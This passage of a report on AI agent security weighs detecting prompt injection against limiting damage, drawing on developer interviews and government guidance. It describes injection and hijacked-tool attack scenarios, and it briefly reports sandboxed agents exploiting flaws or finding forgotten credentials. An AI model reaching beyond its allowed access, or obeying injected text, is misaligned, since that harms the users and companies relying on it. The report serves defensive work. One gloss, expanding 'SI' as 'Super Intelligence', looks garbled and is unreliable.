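The benchmarks in earlier sections measured lost usefulness by counting the tasks that a restricted agent failed. The interviews suggest that teams may also drop a feature before anyone writes a task for it, a loss these benchmarks can't count. But some controls made the product better. One team added human checks partway through long tasks, which let users correct the agent early instead of having to "wait for an hour before getting any feedback".

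### Why teams put controls off

Developers most often mentioned engineering effort as an obstacle, with 22 raising it. Each control added complexity to an already complicated system, and the team had to keep updating the control as new attacks appeared. Twelve described a loss of performance, ten said controls competed with business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure.

Fifteen developers felt limited responsibility for risks that seemed outside their role or were in parts that other teams had built. One team depended on a tool with a vulnerability, but fixing it was "not a priority" for the tool's owners, so the team had to look for workarounds. This may lead teams to put more effort into detection, because they can add a validator to their own agent without asking anyone but usually need the owner's help to narrow what a shared tool can do.

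Ten developers had trouble assessing the risks, often because they had no reliable examples of correct behaviour to test against. Seventeen worried that their controls were inconsistent, since many of the controls also ran on language models. One called such a control "another point of failure". CCPS and EI require a barrier to be auditable, and a validator that nobody can test doesn't meet that standard. Limits in ordinary code, such as the approved list of recipients, are easier to check.

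Developers also tended to rank a risk higher if they didn't know how to fix it, and lower if the fix looked straightforward. A ranking of risks by importance isn't a work plan, but a team that used it as one could spend months on a difficult detector before adding an easy limit. Under the marginal rule, the team would usually add the limit first.

### What interviews at one company can show

The interviews are good evidence that these obstacles exist and of how developers reason about them, but weak evidence of how common each control is. All 35 interviewees worked for IBM, which has an internal AI ethics board and its own governance tools, and all had experience of reducing agent risks, so they were probably more aware of the problem than most developers. They described their own work, and nobody checked whether the controls worked.

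The counts also depend on what people happened to mention. The interviewer didn't read out a list of controls, and each developer drew a bow-tie for only one risk, so a team could easily have had a sandbox and not mentioned it. Even if the 35 were a random sample of all developers, 14 mentions of action validation would be consistent with a true share of about 26 to 56 percent, so the difference between 15 and 14 at the top of the table is not meaningful.

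The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports similar variation among organisations in general. According to its January notice in the Federal Register (2026), some have begun to apply least privilege to their agents, while others use newer methods such as the instruction hierarchy.

### The UK's advice on prompt injection

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre comes closest to a rule for dividing effort between detecting attacks and limiting damage. He wants designers to focus more on fixed safeguards that constrain what the system can do, and less on keeping hostile content away from the model, because a successful injection could do whatever an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do. He says designers should plan for that worst case and consider not using a language model if they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

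He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level, much as in Biba's integrity model. Taken literally, the rule would stop an assistant that had read a stranger's email from sending Priya a summary, because the stranger has no right to send mail from the office worker's account. The company would need an exception, perhaps letting the assistant draft the summary for the office worker to send.

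David C still sees a use for detection. He suggests marking outside text so that the model is less likely to obey it, but warns against filters that look for known phrases. He distrusts any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. His most useful suggestion is to log failed tool calls and respond to them, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. With that logging, a spending cap or an approved list can warn the company of a possible attack as well as restrict what the agent does.

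He wrote this in December 2025, before attack success rates fell sharply on Anthropic's newer models. That drop makes detection more worthwhile than it was. His warning about phrase filters also applies less clearly to trained classifiers. But the worst case is as bad as before, so the argument for prioritizing limits over detection for powerful tools still holds. He doesn't say how much more effort limits deserve.

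### Advice from six agencies

Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. They recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never giving them broad access. The office worker's assistant, which can read payroll files and pay invoices, wouldn't meet these conditions.

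For detection, they recommend injection filters, several independent monitoring systems and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. They say input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also listed live monitoring, alerts and ways to halt an agent among the measures organisations may need.

The agencies recommend limits such as minimal privileges, isolation, approved lists of tools, and credentials that an agent receives only when it needs them for a high-impact action. They also want developers to be able to roll an agent back to a version that behaved well. In their example of how excessive access can also weaken detection, a company lets a procurement agent use its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts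 and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

Human approval should depend on an action's likely impact and how hard it would be to reverse. The agencies name resetting systems, sending outbound network traffic and deleting critical records as actions that may need it. They want designers or operators to decide when approval is necessary, because a misled agent could decide that it isn't. This is a workable way to choose which actions to protect, but it doesn't settle how to protect them. It also doesn't fit well with the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, since an agent limited to those tasks would seldom take actions such as resetting a system.

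The agencies conclude that, until security practices mature, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This conclusion does not compare containment with detection. The document recommends more than a hundred practices but gives little guidance on which to choose if a company can implement only ten.

The IBM developers were much more reluctant than the agencies to give up efficiency. This may be partly because the two groups have different people's losses in mind. A product team notices a missing feature immediately, while its customers or strangers may bear most of the harm from a leak. The agencies wrote partly for operators of critical infrastructure, where one failure can do far more harm than a slow assistant. Weighing harm against efficiency can therefore justify strict limits at a power company and looser ones for a tool that drafts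 meeting notes.

### NIST's work on agent identity

So far, NIST has mostly asked questions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) invited comments on which controls help prevent prompt injection and which can minimise its impact afterwards. These questions match the two sides of a bow-tie diagram. They also asked how to give an agent minimal privileges when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, the same difficulty that made Progent block so much legitimate work on AgentDyn. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing for a talk about the project, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

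NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on those comments, recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials. An assistant that borrows the office worker's login can do everything she can, and the logs may attribute its actions to her. An access key that expires after the task is also much less useful to a thief than a permanent one.

Giving the assistant its own identity offers only limited protection against prompt injection, because a misled assistant would still present valid credentials when it sent the payroll file. It helps because the company can give the assistant fewer rights than the worker has, but the company still has to decide what those rights should be.

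Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who wrote the post, think that safeguards inside the model aren't yet sufficient, and they warn that frequent approval requests teach people to click "allow". They favour sandboxes for agents on users' own computers, but acknowledge that an agent with strictly limited access may still exploit a flaw or find a forgotten credential, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. They don't suggest how to divide effort between the two kinds of safeguard.

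A separate NIST request for information covered agent security more broadly, including ways to constrain and monitor an agent's access. NIST (2026) plans to use the answers for voluntary guidelines. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting to agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the responses, lists limits such as a fixed policy layer, narrow credentials and least privilege among the most common requests.

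Some supporters of agent identities have a commercial interest in them. The respondents who called for them included Okta and Cloudflare, which sell identity and access products, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Researchers at Princeton focused on reliability and argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that work 99.9 to 99.999 percent of the time. For a company whose assistants handle 500,000 tasks a year, that range would mean 5 to 500 failures a year.

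NIST's detailed guidance is still on its way. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) describes plans to adapt the agency's general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. For the identity project, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's official page, offers a summary of the comments and invites more. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the project's current term for AI.)

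Companies can already use a checklist from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, that matches risks with possible controls. For hostile websites, it includes a detector for injected instructions and structured search services that return results without the agent having to read whole pages. For deleted files, it includes asking the user before deleting, keeping a separate copy, and delaying changes to a second copy of a database for a set time. GovTech doesn't rank these controls, so a team with time for only one would have to compare their costs and the damage each could prevent.
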